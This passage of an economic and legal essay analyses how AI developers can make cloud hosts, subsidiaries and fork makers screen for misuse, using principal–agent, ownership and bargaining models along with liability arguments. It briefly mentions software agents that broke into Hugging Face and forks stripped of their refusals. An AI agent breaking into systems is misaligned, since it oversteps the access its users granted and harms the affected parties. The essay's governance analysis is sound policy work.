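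Each release of a stronger open model also loosens the standard for the next one if developers ask only whether a new model is more dangerous than existing open models. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases in risk can add up this way, and recommend reviewing the total periodically. Since 28 August, a developer with a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 has been able to say, correctly, that attackers can already download an equally capable model.

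## The principal–agent model and the arrangements it fits

When a developer lets another company run its model, some of the work of preventing misuse passes to that company. A cloud host, for example, may have to pay people to review suspicious conversations, and the developer may not be able to see whether they do it properly. Economists analyse such problems with the principal–agent model, in which one party (the principal) gets another (the agent) to act for it and can't fully observe what the agent does.

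### Hidden action and hidden information

Ross's *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973) describes agency as one party, the agent, acting for another, the principal, in some range of decisions. He thought nearly every contract had an element of agency, including employment contracts. In his version, the principal sets a fee schedule, which ties the agent's pay to the result, and the agent does whatever suits it best under that schedule. If the principal could check that the agent obeyed, it could simply tell the agent what to do, but checking may cost more than it is worth.

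Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, distinguishes hidden action from hidden information. With hidden action, the principal can't see what the agent does and can't work it out from the result, because luck also affects the result. A patient can't easily judge a doctor's diligence, for instance, because treatment can fail even when the doctor is careful. With hidden information, the agent knows something the principal doesn't, so the principal may see exactly what the agent did without knowing whether it was the right choice.

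A developer can face both problems with a cloud host. The developer may not know whether the host's reviewers read the conversations that a classifier flags or click through them without reading. Even if it sees that the host has approved a customer who asks about hacking, it may not know what the host knows about that customer's business.

These problems cost money even when nobody cheats. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) divide the cost into three parts: the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on reassuring the principal (bonding), and the cost of the decisions the agent still makes that the principal would not have made (the residual loss). A developer that pays for an audit is monitoring, and a host that pays for an independent security certificate is bonding. The residual loss includes misuse that happens because the host screens less than the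 developer would, but not misuse that gets past the best screening anyone could reasonably buy.

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, gives the mathematical version that economists still build on. The agent chooses an action *a*, and the outcome *x* depends on the action and on chance. The principal sees only *x*, so it offers a payment *s*(*x*) that depends on the outcome alone. *U* is the value the agent puts on the payment, *V* is what the action costs the agent, and E is the average over everything that chance might do. The contract has to satisfy two conditions:

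- **Participation:** E[*U*(*s*(*x*))] − *V*(*a*) must be at least as much as the agent could get elsewhere, or the agent won't sign.
- **Incentive:** *a* must be the action that gives the agent the highest value of E[*U*(*s*(*x*))] − *V*(*a*), or the agent will do something else.

If the principal could observe the agent's action, it could penalise every action except the one it wanted, and the incentive condition would no longer matter.

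The principal and the agent can disagree for different reasons. Harris and Raviv (1979) point out that in some earlier work, including Ross's, the two differ only in their attitude to risk, whereas in most agency relationships the agent would also rather work less. Screening creates a conflict over effort because the host pays for it and the developer gets much of the benefit.

### Legal agents and AI agents

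Lawyers use "agent" more narrowly than economists. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard American summary of the law, which requires both sides to agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under its control. The agent then owes the principal a duty of loyalty, and may not compete with the principal or help its competitors. The same people can be agents under one definition but not the other. Jensen and Meckling treat a company's managers as a pure case of agents for its shareholders, while the *Restatement* holds that directors are not true agents of the shareholders.

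A cloud host is usually an agent only in the economist's sense. Microsoft sells OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the same catalogue, which would be unusual for a legal agent that owed loyalty to either company. Analysing Microsoft as an economic agent therefore doesn't make it a legal agent or make a developer responsible for what Microsoft does.

People in AI also use "agent" for software that plans and carries out tasks, such as the OpenAI systems that broke into Hugging Face. Kolt applies the principal–agent model to that software, with the user as principal, and argues that the usual remedies may not work on it. Money and reputation may not motivate an AI system, it may act too fast for people to follow, and its failures often come from a lack of competence rather than motivation.

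These objections are much weaker when the agent is a company. A cloud host wants revenue, keeps accounts and can lose a lawsuit. Its staff may still lack the skill to recognise a request for help with a pathogen. A penalty won't give them that skill, but it gives the host a reason to hire people who have it.

### When a partner will pay to screen

Suppose a partner hosts a model and must decide whether to screen its customers' requests for misuse. Screening costs *c* a year and lowers the chance that investigators trace a serious incident to the partner that year from *p*₀ to *p*₁. If they do trace one, the partner loses *S*, including penalties, cancelled contracts and departing customers.

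A partner that doesn't screen expects to lose *p*₀*S* a year. One that does expects to lose *c* + *p*₁*S*. Screening is at least as cheap when *c* + *p*₁*S* ≤ *p*₀*S*, which rearranges to:

(*p*₀ − *p*₁)*S* ≥ *c*

This is Holmstrom's incentive condition for an agent with only two possible actions. In an example with invented numbers, screening costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a traced incident from 0.30 to 0.10. The partner will then screen only if *S* is at least $2 million ÷ 0.20, or $10 million.

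| Loss after a traced incident (*S*) | Expected cost without screening | Expected cost with screening | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $1.5 million | $2.5 million | Don't screen |
| $10 million | $3 million | $3 million | Equal |
| $15 million | $4.5 million | $3.5 million | Screen |

The calculation assumes that the partner cares only about its average cost, knows the probabilities, has at most one traced incident a year, and loses the same amount from it whether or not it screened. It also assumes that screening doesn't drive away paying customers. A partner that dislikes risk might screen at a somewhat lower *S*, because screening makes a large loss less likely.

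The required size of *S* depends on how often investigators can trace an incident to the host responsible. Suppose screening cuts the chance of any incident from 60% to 20%. If investigators trace half of all incidents, the chances of a traced incident are the 0.30 and 0.10 above. If they could trace only a quarter, those chances would be 0.15 and 0.05, and *S* would have to be $20 million.

The same numbers show why the developer and the partner disagree. If each incident does $10 million of damage to other people, screening prevents an average of $4 million of damage a year for $2 million, so it is worth doing. But a partner that stands to lose $5 million after a traced incident avoids an average of only $1 million of losses a year by screening, which is less than the $2 million cost, so it won't screen.

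A very large penalty alone can't solve this, because the partner also has to be willing to sign the contract. At *S* = $50 million, even a partner that screened would expect to lose $7 million a year, including the cost of screening, so it would ask for better terms or host a different model. A small partner would also go bankrupt before it paid $50 million, so raising the penalty above what it owns has no further effect.

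### A subsidiary

The principal–agent model fits a subsidiary well, because Jensen and Meckling expect agency costs at every level of an organisation. The agent is best thought of as the manager who runs the subsidiary. The parent would achieve little by fining the subsidiary itself, because it would mostly be moving its own money around.

The manager makes the same calculation as the partner, but with personal gains and losses instead of the company's. Suppose that screening would slow sales and cost the manager $40,000 in bonus, while cutting the chance of a traced incident by the same 0.20. The manager will favour screening if an incident would cost them personally at least $200,000, perhaps through dismissal. The parent could also stop tying the bonus to sales, which would remove most of the temptation to skip screening without the threat of a penalty.

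A parent company can deal with hidden action by an affiliate more cheaply than a developer can with an outside company. Jensen and Meckling count budget restrictions and operating rules as monitoring, and a parent can impose both. For example, it can pay for the screening from a central budget that the manager can't spend on anything else.

Hidden information is harder to remove. Arrow notes that units in a decentralised firm can know more about their own work than headquarters does, and may have reasons to withhold what they know. A manager who wants a bigger budget might report that screening costs $3 million when it costs $2 million, and the parent would need its own engineers to dispute the figure.

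None of this helps if the parent doesn't want the screening. xAI's restrictions on Grok's images differed between X and the separate app. The principal–agent model can explain this difference if the managers did less than the owner wanted, but not if the owner wanted nothing more.

### A cloud partner

The principal–agent model fits a cloud partnership better when the developer has delegated more of the screening. It fits poorly on Microsoft Foundry, where Anthropic runs Claude itself and Microsoft has little screening it could neglect, and best on Amazon Bedrock, where AWS does the reviewing and Anthropic does not see it.

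An audit lets a developer penalise a lack of screening before any incident happens. If an auditor visits in a given year with probability *q*, always notices missing screening and triggers a penalty *F*, the condition becomes (*p*₀ − *p*₁)*S* + *qF* ≥ *c*. For the partner that would lose only $5 million after an incident, screening reduces expected losses by $1 million. An unannounced audit one year in five, with a $5 million penalty, adds another $1 million, bringing the total to the $2 million cost of screening.

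Even an imperfect audit can be useful, because in Holmstrom's model any extra information about what the agent did can make both sides better off. But that result leaves out the cost of getting the information, and Ross's warning about expensive monitoring applies to a developer with dozens of small hosts. An audit also has to examine the right thing. The audits that Moonshot was reportedly discussing with cloud companies would count the tokens those companies sold, which would protect Moonshot's revenue but reveal little about the companies' screening.

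A developer with several hosts can compare them to judge whether incidents come from bad luck or carelessness. Bad luck is the more likely explanation if a new jailbreak causes incidents at every host in the same month. A host that has five times as many incidents as others with similar customers has probably been careless.

The right to terminate a contract raises *S* by putting the partner's future profits at risk. A host that earns $8 million a year from a model, with two years left on its contract, would lose $16 million if the developer terminated it, more than enough to make the host screen in the example. If the host could move its customers to a rival model and still earn $7 million a year, termination would cost it only $2 million. The threat also weakens as the contract nears its end, unless the host expects to renew.

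Partners must also believe that the developer will carry out a threat to terminate. OpenAI had a clear right to stop supplying Cursor but in the end kept supplying it. If a host expects the developer to terminate after only half of traced incidents, the loss from termination has to be twice as large to have the same effect as certain termination.

Sharing revenue gives a partner a reason to sell more, but not to screen more. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analysed agents with several tasks, and the lesson usually drawn from their work is that strong rewards for an easily measured task pull effort away from tasks that are harder to measure. Misuse prevented is harder to count than tokens sold, so a developer may do better to supplement money with rules. Holmstrom's prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how his work moved from narrow pay for performance to firms that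 also make extensive use of non-financial instruments. In hosting, a rule might require the partner to run a classifier that the developer supplies. This would also lower the partner's cost, *c*. If *c* fell to $500,000, a loss of $2.5 million would be enough to make the partner screen.

Reputation can raise *S* without a contract. Arrow observes that ethics and reputation do much to keep professionals honest, although the economic models of his day mostly left them out. A cloud company that sells storage and security to banks has a lot to lose from a scandal over one model. But its reputation suffers only if the public blames it, and people may remember which model a criminal used without ever learning who hosted it. Some customers also dislike screening, as the objections to Fable 5's retention rule showed.

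If the developer insures a partner against losses from an incident, the partner has less reason to prevent one. Holmstrom shows that when the insurer cannot observe precautions, the best accident policy has a deductible, so the insured person pays the first part of any loss. If an incident would cost the host $30 million, the developer in the example could cover up to $20 million and still leave the host with the $10 million loss that makes screening worthwhile.

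The same idea helps with hidden information. Arrow describes insurers sorting their customers by offering cheaper cover to those who accept a higher deductible. A developer could offer hosts a $2 million discount in exchange for an extra $10 million penalty after a traced incident. A host with a 10% chance of an incident would expect to pay $1 million in penalties and would take the offer. A host with a 30% chance would expect to pay $3 million and would refuse. The developer would learn from these choices which hosts are riskier, something it couldn't observe.

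Real contracts may be much cruder than this. Arrow points out that doctors' fees don't depend on whether the patient recovers, though the theory suggests that they should. Complicated terms are expensive to draft and check, and both sides tend to prefer simple ones. Most hosting agreements are secret, and nobody has published figures for *c*, *p*₀, *p*₁ or *S* at a real host, so the theory is more useful for working out whether a contract term encourages or discourages screening than for predicting whether a particular company will screen.

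### When use pays more than misuse costs

Screening usually turns some paying customers away. Some of them are misusing the model, and others are harmless people whom the classifier blocks by mistake, as happened to programmers after Anthropic tightened Fable 5's safeguards. If the partner loses *b* in profit from these customers, it will screen only when:

(*p*₀ − *p*₁)*S* ≥ *c* + *b*

Suppose the customers that screening drives away would have brought in $4 million a year, with negligible running costs. Suppose also that the host keeps 70% of revenue, the smallest share it would have under the split Moonshot reportedly wanted for Kimi K3. Then *b* is $2.8 million, and the loss needed to make the host screen rises from $10 million to $24 million. If the host kept only half the revenue, the loss needed would be $20 million. A smaller share for the host reduces its temptation to skip screening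 but increases the developer's, because the developer earns more from the same doubtful customers.

A partner can therefore find it profitable to host a model and let misuse continue. Suppose a host earns $20 million a year before the costs of screening and incidents, and would lose $5 million after a traced incident. Even if screening drove no customers away, the host would expect to keep $18.5 million without screening and $17.5 million with it, so it would sign the contract but would not screen unless something else changed.

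A host's decision to screen depends on the profit that screening would sacrifice, not on its total profit, so the most profitable hosts are not necessarily the most careless. If the developer could really take the model away, and the host had nothing comparable to sell instead, the $20 million a year would become part of *S* and give the host a strong reason to screen. The partner to worry about is one that earns a lot from customers it ought to refuse and could easily replace the model.

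## Where the principal–agent model fails

The principal–agent model can fail when a stranger runs a fork, because that person may have signed nothing and may have nothing the developer can take away. The model still applies to a host that could easily replace the developer's AI model. Such a host is hard to influence, but it has signed a contract and stands to lose something.

### Five conditions

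The model takes five things for granted:

1. The agent does a task on the principal's behalf.
2. Both sides have accepted an agreement.
3. The principal can observe some outcome and attribute it to the agent.
4. The principal can set rewards or penalties that depend on that outcome.
5. The principal can end the relationship.

Ross's definition of agency supplies the first condition, and Holmstrom's model requires the next three. His participation condition assumes that the agent can accept or refuse an offer. His payment *s*(*x*) assumes that the principal can see the outcome *x* and vary the payment. The fifth condition matters in lasting relationships, because lost future business is often the largest penalty a developer can threaten.

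An arrangement can fall short of a condition of the principal–agent model in degree or in kind. A developer that audits a host too rarely falls short in degree, because it could pay for more audits. The failure is one of kind when the developer has no contract with the person running its model, because there are no terms to strengthen.

A subsidiary's manager meets all five conditions. The parent assigns the work, hires the manager, reads the accounts, sets the bonus and can dismiss the manager. Sister companies fit the model less well because a developer can't dismiss a sister company's managers, so the principal is the parent that owns both. When a larger company owns the developer, as Google owns DeepMind, the developer is itself the agent.

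A cloud partner meets the conditions less fully. It sells the model for its own profit, though it screens customers partly on the developer's behalf. Anthropic doesn't receive the prompts that customers send through Amazon Bedrock, so it has a harder time observing the outcome. On a disconnected network such as the Pentagon's, a developer can refuse to renew the contract but can't shut down the copies already there, so the fifth condition isn't met at all for those copies.

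The clinic that runs a modified open-weight model on its own machine fails the first condition, because it is summarising its own patients' notes and the developer never asked it to. The clinic doesn't become the developer's agent just because the developer might gain from forks, which spread its reputation and train engineers to use its models. Similarly, the owner of a new car park doesn't become the agent of a neighbouring shop that gains from it.

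Whether the second condition holds depends on how people got the weights, because someone who copied them from a stranger may never have accepted the developer's licence. The developer would struggle to get that person to sign. Under Holmstrom's participation condition, an agent must do at least as well under the contract as they could elsewhere, and this person can already run the same weights without a contract.

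| Condition | Subsidiary's manager | Cloud partner | Stranger with a fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a task for the developer | Yes | Partly | No |
| Has accepted an agreement | Yes | Yes | Only if they accepted the licence |
| Outcome can be observed and attributed | Usually | Depends on logs and audits | Sometimes, by testing the fork |
| Developer sets rewards or penalties | Yes | Yes, within the contract | Almost never |
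| Developer can end the relationship | Yes | Yes, except for copies on closed premises | No, though it may be able to end the licence |

When a fork's maker is a stranger to the developer, only the third failure is clearly a matter of degree, because better tests would catch more forks. But the maker isn't always a stranger. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 under what Moonshot called an authorised commercial partnership, so Cursor was probably a partner in every relevant sense, even though it had modified the weights.

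### The penalty a fork's maker would have to face

Suppose that somebody could penalise a fork's maker for carelessness. In the earlier calculation for a host, *p*₀ and *p*₁ were the chances of a traced incident. For forks it helps to separate the harm from the tracing. Let *p*₀ and *p*₁ be the chances that the fork causes serious harm in a year, without and with precautions, and let *q* be the chance that investigators trace the harm to the fork's maker. (In the earlier discussion of audits, *q* was the chance of an audit.) The maker will take precautions that cost *c* only if the penalty *S* satisfies:

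*q*(*p*₀ − *p*₁)*S* ≥ *c*

In the earlier example, precautions cost $2 million and cut the chance of harm from 0.30 to 0.10. If investigators trace every harm, a penalty of $10 million is enough to make the precautions worth their cost. If they trace one in 20, the penalty has to be $2 million ÷ (0.05 × 0.20), or $200 million.

| Chance of tracing (*q*) | Smallest sufficient penalty |
|---|---|
| 100% | $10 million |
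| 50% | $20 million |
| 25% | $40 million |
| 5% | $200 million |
| 1% | $1 billion |

Nobody has measured *q* for forks, and it depends on more than the success rate of a tracing test. Before a test can help, somebody has to notice the harm, suspect that a model contributed to it and get access to that model. Afterwards, somebody has to find the person behind the fork. If each of those four steps succeeds half the time, *q* is about 6% even with a perfect test.

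Most people who make forks don't have $200 million, and as with a small host, a penalty larger than their wealth has no extra effect. A fork's maker who owns $1 million and has a 5% chance of being traced would find it worthwhile to spend at most $10,000 on precautions. If tracing were certain, that would rise only to $200,000. A prison sentence isn't limited by wealth in the same way, but a developer can't impose one.

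A large penalty also makes hiding more attractive. Suppose the penalty is $200 million, the maker could pay it, and an anonymous account would cut the chance of being traced from 5% to 1%. A maker who takes precautions and stays visible expects to lose $3 million ($2 million on precautions and $1 million in penalties). One who takes no precautions and hides expects to lose $600,000 plus the cost of hiding. Holmstrom's model includes the agent's choice of how hard to work, but not a maker's choice of how easy they are to find.

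The calculation still assumes that somebody has the right to impose *S*. A developer can't fine someone it has no contract with, and a copyright claim over weights may fail. A legislature could create a penalty, but the fork's maker would then be obeying the law as a member of the public, not acting as the developer's agent.

### Partners that serve several developers or a government

The principal–agent model can fail even when no one has published a model's weights. Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry sell models from several developers, each with its own terms, so one agent serves several principals. Economists call this common agency, which is also the title of a 1986 paper by Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston.

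Suppose a cloud company could screen two developers' models with one system that costs $2 million a year and lowers each model's chance of a traced incident by 10 percentage points. If each developer's contract charges the host $10 million for a traced incident, screening saves the host an average of $2 million a year, which just covers the cost. If one developer drops its penalty, the other must double its own to $20 million to keep screening worthwhile for the host. Each developer would prefer that the other impose the penalty, because a host that faces heavy penalties will ask for better terms.

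If a host has a fixed number of reviewers, a developer that raises its penalty may also draw reviewers away from another developer's traffic, leaving that traffic less protected. Developers could reduce both problems by agreeing on one screening standard for their hosts, so the principal–agent model fails only partly in these cases.

A government can command a partner as well as bargain with it. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over forbidden uses, a contractor that deployed Claude in military systems had to weigh Anthropic's terms against the risk that the Pentagon would cut off its military work. If breaking the terms would cost such a contractor $50 million and losing the military work would cost it $500 million, it could be expected to break the terms.

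In principle, a developer could offer a partner more than even a very large customer does, but no incentive, however large, can override a law that forbids what the developer wants. For example, no contract with Anthropic could have obliged Amazon to keep Fable 5 available to people whom the June export directive barred.

### Partners that fund and supply the developer

A penalty works only if the principal can bear the consequences of imposing it. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the developer supplies the base model and the computers for fine-tuning it, while the downstream firm supplies specialised data and expertise. Two firms, for example, fine-tune OpenAI's models on their own legal data. Each side needs the other, but the developer keeps control of both the weights and the computers.

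Amazon's relationship with Anthropic is closer to the reverse of a developer directing its agent. Amazon is Anthropic's agent when it hosts Anthropic's models, but as a shareholder it is also one of the principals for whom Anthropic's managers work. It also supplies computers that Anthropic needs to train its next model, and in November 2024 Anthropic named Amazon's cloud business its primary training partner.

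Suppose a host's poor screening costs a developer in this position an average of $4 million a year. If ending the contract would cost the developer $30 million a year in lost sales, and perhaps delay its next model, it won't end the contract over screening. The host can work this out too, so the threat of termination adds nothing to *S*, however much termination would cost the host.

The developer can reduce this dependence by using several suppliers and selling through several clouds, as Anthropic does. How badly the principal–agent model fails therefore depends on how much the developer relies on any one company, but it can take years to build a second source of enough computing power to train a leading model.

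### Long chains of intermediaries

The developer may have a good contract with its partner and still know little about the people using its model. A cloud company might sell access to a software firm, which sells a chatbot to a recruitment agency, which uses it on behalf of an employer. No single company sees or controls the whole chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that users know most about how they will use a system but may not know about faults that companies earlier in the chain have found.

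*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) represents such arrangements as networks of models and datasets. One of its examples is an app that summarises doctors' visits using a language model that one organisation trained and another fine-tuned on data from two hospitals. Because these contributions blend together, it may be impossible to tell whose caused an invented symptom in a summary. The app's maker may also not know that two of its suppliers used the same data. Both problems make it harder to attribute an outcome to an agent.

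Penalties also weaken along the chain. Suppose someone misuses a model three contracts away from the developer, and each company identifies and penalises the next one down only half the time. The last company faces the penalty one time in eight. If a $10 million penalty would have been enough under a direct contract that was always enforced, the penalty here would have to be $80 million.

The developer still has strong control over a hosted chain, because updating the model can change every product built on it, including products the developer has never heard of. Hopkins and colleagues point out that companies further down the chain may be unable to reverse such a change. However, updating the model is a crude way to deal with one careless company, because it affects all the others too.

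### Residual control rights

Another branch of economics starts with residual control rights, the owner's rights to decide whatever a contract leaves open. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) give the example of a publisher that has paid for a set number of copies of a book and then wants another print run. If the contract doesn't cover the extra run, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print it.

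Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, reduce ownership to the right to exclude other people from an asset. An employer can fire one worker and keep the rest, while a company that buys a service from an outside firm can only stop dealing with the whole firm. This captures the difference between an affiliate and a partner well. A parent company can replace a careless review team at its subsidiary. If Anthropic were unhappy with AWS's reviewers, it couldn't dismiss them, and its last resort would be to take Claude off Bedrock.

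The theory also explains why developers don't buy all their partners. Grossman and Hart argue that an owner can't promise to interfere only when interference would help, because residual rights cover what nobody could specify in advance. If a developer buys a partner, the partner's manager then has less reason to put effort into the business, because the developer can redirect it.

Grossman and Hart also assume that ownership alone doesn't let anyone observe more, because separate companies can agree to the same audits. This assumption seems too strong for AI hosting, where a parent can demand a new kind of log without having negotiated for it. They allow for this in a footnote, which suggests that the right to audit may sometimes be a residual right.

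Hart and Moore illustrate their theory with a luxury yacht. A chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that will be worth 240 to the only customer, a tycoon. They can't sign a long-term contract, so everyone whose cooperation is essential will later bargain over the 240 and split it equally. If the skipper owns the yacht, the split is three ways, so the chef expects 80 and doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable and the split is two ways, so the chef expects 120 and learns it.

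The same arithmetic applies to companies that build on AI models, with a software firm as the chef, a hospital as the tycoon and the developer of a closed model as the skipper. Adapting the model to the hospital's records would cost the firm 100, but it expects to receive only 80 if the developer can cut it off later. With open weights, the firm needs only the hospital's cooperation and expects 120, so it does the work. The developer gets nothing from this bargain, so it needs some other reason to publish the weights.

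This theory of ownership depends on the owner's power to exclude others from using an asset, which the developer loses by publishing the weights. Any number of people can run copies of a file at once, whereas only one crew can sail a yacht. By Hart and Moore's definition, each holder effectively owns their copy. The clinic decides who uses the model on its machine and what the model does there, even if the developer holds the copyright. This theory describes forks better than the principal–agent model does because it doesn't require a relationship between the clinic and the developer.

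However, the theory explains screening poorly. Grossman and Hart's model assumes that each manager can see what the other has invested, so it doesn't address a developer's uncertainty about whether AWS's reviewers actually read the conversations they approve. Both papers also focus on gains to the bargaining parties, who don't include the victims of misuse.

### Bargaining between a developer and an adapter

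Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, treat the developer and the company that adapts its model as two businesses making a deal, neither of which works for the other. Their game has three steps:

1. The two companies agree on *δ*, the developer's share of the revenue.
2. The developer pays to bring the model to a performance level *α*₀.
3. The adapter pays to raise it to *α*₁.

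In the simplest version, revenue equals the model's final level, *α*₁. In one example, the companies agree that the developer will take 80% of revenue. The developer brings the model to 21 and the adapter raises it to 25, so the developer receives 20 and the adapter 5, before costs.

Suppose that reaching *α*₀ costs the developer *k*₀*α*₀² and that the improvement costs the adapter *k*₁(*α*₁ − *α*₀)². Each company invests until a further improvement would cost it more than its share of the extra revenue. That gives:

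*α*₀ = *δ*/(2*k*₀) and *α*₁ − *α*₀ = (1 − *δ*)/(2*k*₁)

If *k*₀ is 1 and *k*₁ is 0.5, improvement is cheaper for the adapter than for the developer. A developer that could dictate the split would then take only two-thirds of the revenue. It would earn 1/3 after costs, compared with 1/4 if it took all the revenue, because an adapter with no share would improve nothing. So the game explains why a powerful developer may share revenue generously even when it can easily observe what the adapter does.

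Laufer and colleagues also sort adapters into contributors, who improve the model, free-riders, who sell it unchanged, and abstainers, who make no deal. A free-rider in this sense still pays the developer its share, so a cloud company that resells a model unchanged and splits the revenue would count as one.

In the game, both companies get nothing if they fail to agree, but this stops being true once the weights are public. Suppose the developer in the example has already published its model at *α*₀ = 1/3. The adapter earns 1/6 after costs if it accepts the two-thirds split, but 5/6 if it refuses, because it then keeps all the revenue and raises performance to 4/3. It will refuse, and the developer will have spent 1/9 on training and earned no revenue. The adapter would pay only for something that doesn't come with the weights, such as hosting, early access to the next model or a licence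 its lawyers require.

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, extend the game by letting the developer choose how open to be. A fully open model brings the developer a better reputation instead of a share of the revenue, and the adapter pays to run it. Suppose that reputation is worth half of the final performance, the developer's share for a closed model is also half, and running costs are a tenth. Without regulation, their equations give these payoffs to the developer at the two extremes:

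| Performance before adaptation | Payoff if fully open | Payoff if almost closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| 1.0 | −0.275 | 0.40 |

In Qiu and colleagues' model, the developer prefers to open a weak AI model and close a strong one, though partial openness might suit it better than fully opening or closing either. They find a similar pattern in the market, where Google, for example, has released open models that are less capable than its closed ones. Part of the result follows from their assumption that a more capable model costs more to release openly. Still, their model offers a reason for a developer to give up control voluntarily, which the principal–agent model doesn't.

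Bargaining models can also represent a careless developer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer and an adapter that can both invest in safety, and a regulator that sets minimum safety levels. In a simple case, the two companies split revenue equally, each unit of safety adds 2 units of revenue, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, the developer raises safety to 0.5 and the adapter then raises it to 1.0.

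If the regulator requires the adapter to deliver at least 0.9, the developer can stop investing. The adapter still finds it worthwhile to reach 0.9 alone but goes no further, so the rule lowers safety from 1.0 to 0.9. Laufer and colleagues find that this can happen under a wide range of assumptions when a weak rule covers only adapters. The simple case assumes that safety raises revenue, which is doubtful for safeguards that turn paying customers away. But it shows how a safety rule could reduce safety, a possibility the principal–agent model leaves out when it treats the developer only as a supervisor.

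### Indirect governance

Governments and international organisations act through third parties that they don't fully control, partly to get expertise that they lack themselves. *Two logics of indirect governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) compares delegation, in which a principal acts through an agent, with orchestration, in which an organisation works through an intermediary that it can't command.

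Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2018), in *The governor's dilemma*, add trusteeship and co-optation. The governor can grant authority to an intermediary or enlist one that already has authority of its own, and can then supervise it closely or leave it largely free. Although their examples come from politics, they argue that the theory applies to private governance too. Applied to AI, the four modes might look like this:

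| Mode | Source of the intermediary's authority | Supervision | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | The developer | Close | A subsidiary runs the developer's classifier on the parent's orders |
| Trusteeship | The developer | Loose | AWS reviews Fable 5 traffic that Anthropic doesn't see |
| Co-optation | Its own position | Close | A large cloud company accepts Moonshot's terms and audits in order to host Kimi K3 |
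| Orchestration | Its own position | Loose | Hugging Face encourages fork makers to use a filter that the developer has published |

Orchestration is this theory's most useful addition because it needs neither a contract nor a penalty. A developer can publish a safety filter, explain how to test a fork and help a model library label its files. The developer can't force anyone to use them, but many fork makers don't want their models to cause harm and will accept free help.

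The theory also explains why arrangements keep changing. Abbott and colleagues describe a trade-off between competence and control. A competent intermediary tends to have its own knowledge and resources, which make it harder to direct, while strict control can stop it from using them. Anthropic gave up some control within months of Fable 5's launch, when it left the review of the model's traffic on Bedrock to AWS.

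The weakness of orchestration is that it requires a willing intermediary. Someone who fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals and sells the result to criminals is one of the people whose behaviour the developer wants to change, so the developer can't govern through them. The four modes are also little help in predicting how much screening a given host will do, which the incentive condition does at least roughly.

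### The principal–agent model as a checklist

A defender of the principal–agent model could accept all of these failures and still use it to work out what is missing. Abbott and colleagues say they "extend principal-agent theory", and delegation remains one of their four modes. Each unmet condition suggests a remedy. A developer could require people to accept terms before downloading the weights, add a watermark to make forks easier to trace, or ask for a deposit that it can keep after a breach. A developer that needs to be able to end the relationship can keep the model on its own machines.

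The incentive condition helps to choose between these remedies. A fork's maker who owns $1 million would have no financial reason to spend $2 million on precautions, because even certain tracing would justify spending only $200,000. Cheaper precautions could work. If the developer supplied a filter that cost the maker $5,000 a year to run and reduced harm by as much, a $500,000 penalty would be enough even with a 5% chance of tracing. For makers who mean no harm but have little money, the developer may therefore achieve more by making precautions cheaper than by improving tracing. Makers who profit from having no safeguards would count the lost profit as a cost, so they wouldn't adopt even a free filter.

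This is a good defence, but a checklist of missing controls implies that the developer ought to have them. The clinic breaches no duty to the developer by keeping its patients' records private. Demanding a deposit and a log from every user could make a fork resemble a partnership, but it would also remove much of what people gain from open weights.

Meeting all five conditions doesn't guarantee safety either. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) lists several conflicts of interest, drawing on Jensen and Meckling, and includes collusion between principal and agent against third parties. A developer and a host may have a clear contract, accurate accounts and a well-designed bonus, but still split the revenue from customers they should have refused, so that the developer gets what it wants from its agent while other people are harmed.

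## Legal responsibility for modified models

Someone hurt by a modified model usually has no contract with its developer or with the person who modified it. Legislation and the general law of negligence determine whether anyone had a duty to prevent the harm or has to pay for it. Lawmakers therefore have to decide how much responsibility to leave with a developer that can no longer control the model.

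### The argument that responsibility should follow control

The case for excusing the developer has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A legal duty is worth imposing because it leads somebody to prevent harm.
2. It can do that only if the person who has the duty is able to prevent the harm.
3. After publication, the developer can't observe, correct or withdraw a fork, but the person running it can.
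4. The law should therefore hold the person running the fork responsible, not the developer.

The first premise leaves out compensation. An injured patient needs someone to pay, and the maker of a fork may have no money. The second premise is mostly right, but a developer that had to pay for harm it couldn't prevent might publish fewer models. Defenders of open weights fear that outcome, though critics would welcome it.

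The main objection is that the third premise considers the developer's control only after publication. Before publication the developer had full control of the model, and it chose to give that control up permanently, knowing that somebody would probably remove the model's refusals. A person who releases an invasive fish into a river can't get it back either, but being unable to undo the release is a reason to expect more care beforehand rather than an excuse afterwards.

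Defenders of open release argue that the people who modify and deploy a model are the ones who decide to do harm. A knife manufacturer knows that somebody will eventually stab someone with its product, and the law still punishes the attacker. This comparison works well for a model that adds little to what criminals can already do, as OpenAI argued was true of gpt-oss, but it is weak for a model that would give a novice a weapon they couldn't otherwise get.

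The developer's decision to publish a model is separate from the modifier's decision to misuse it, so the law can attach a duty to each. Doing so is also practical, according to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), because neither party can manage all the risk alone. A modifier may know little about how the original model was built, and the developer can't predict every modification.

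### When a modifier becomes a provider under the EU AI Act

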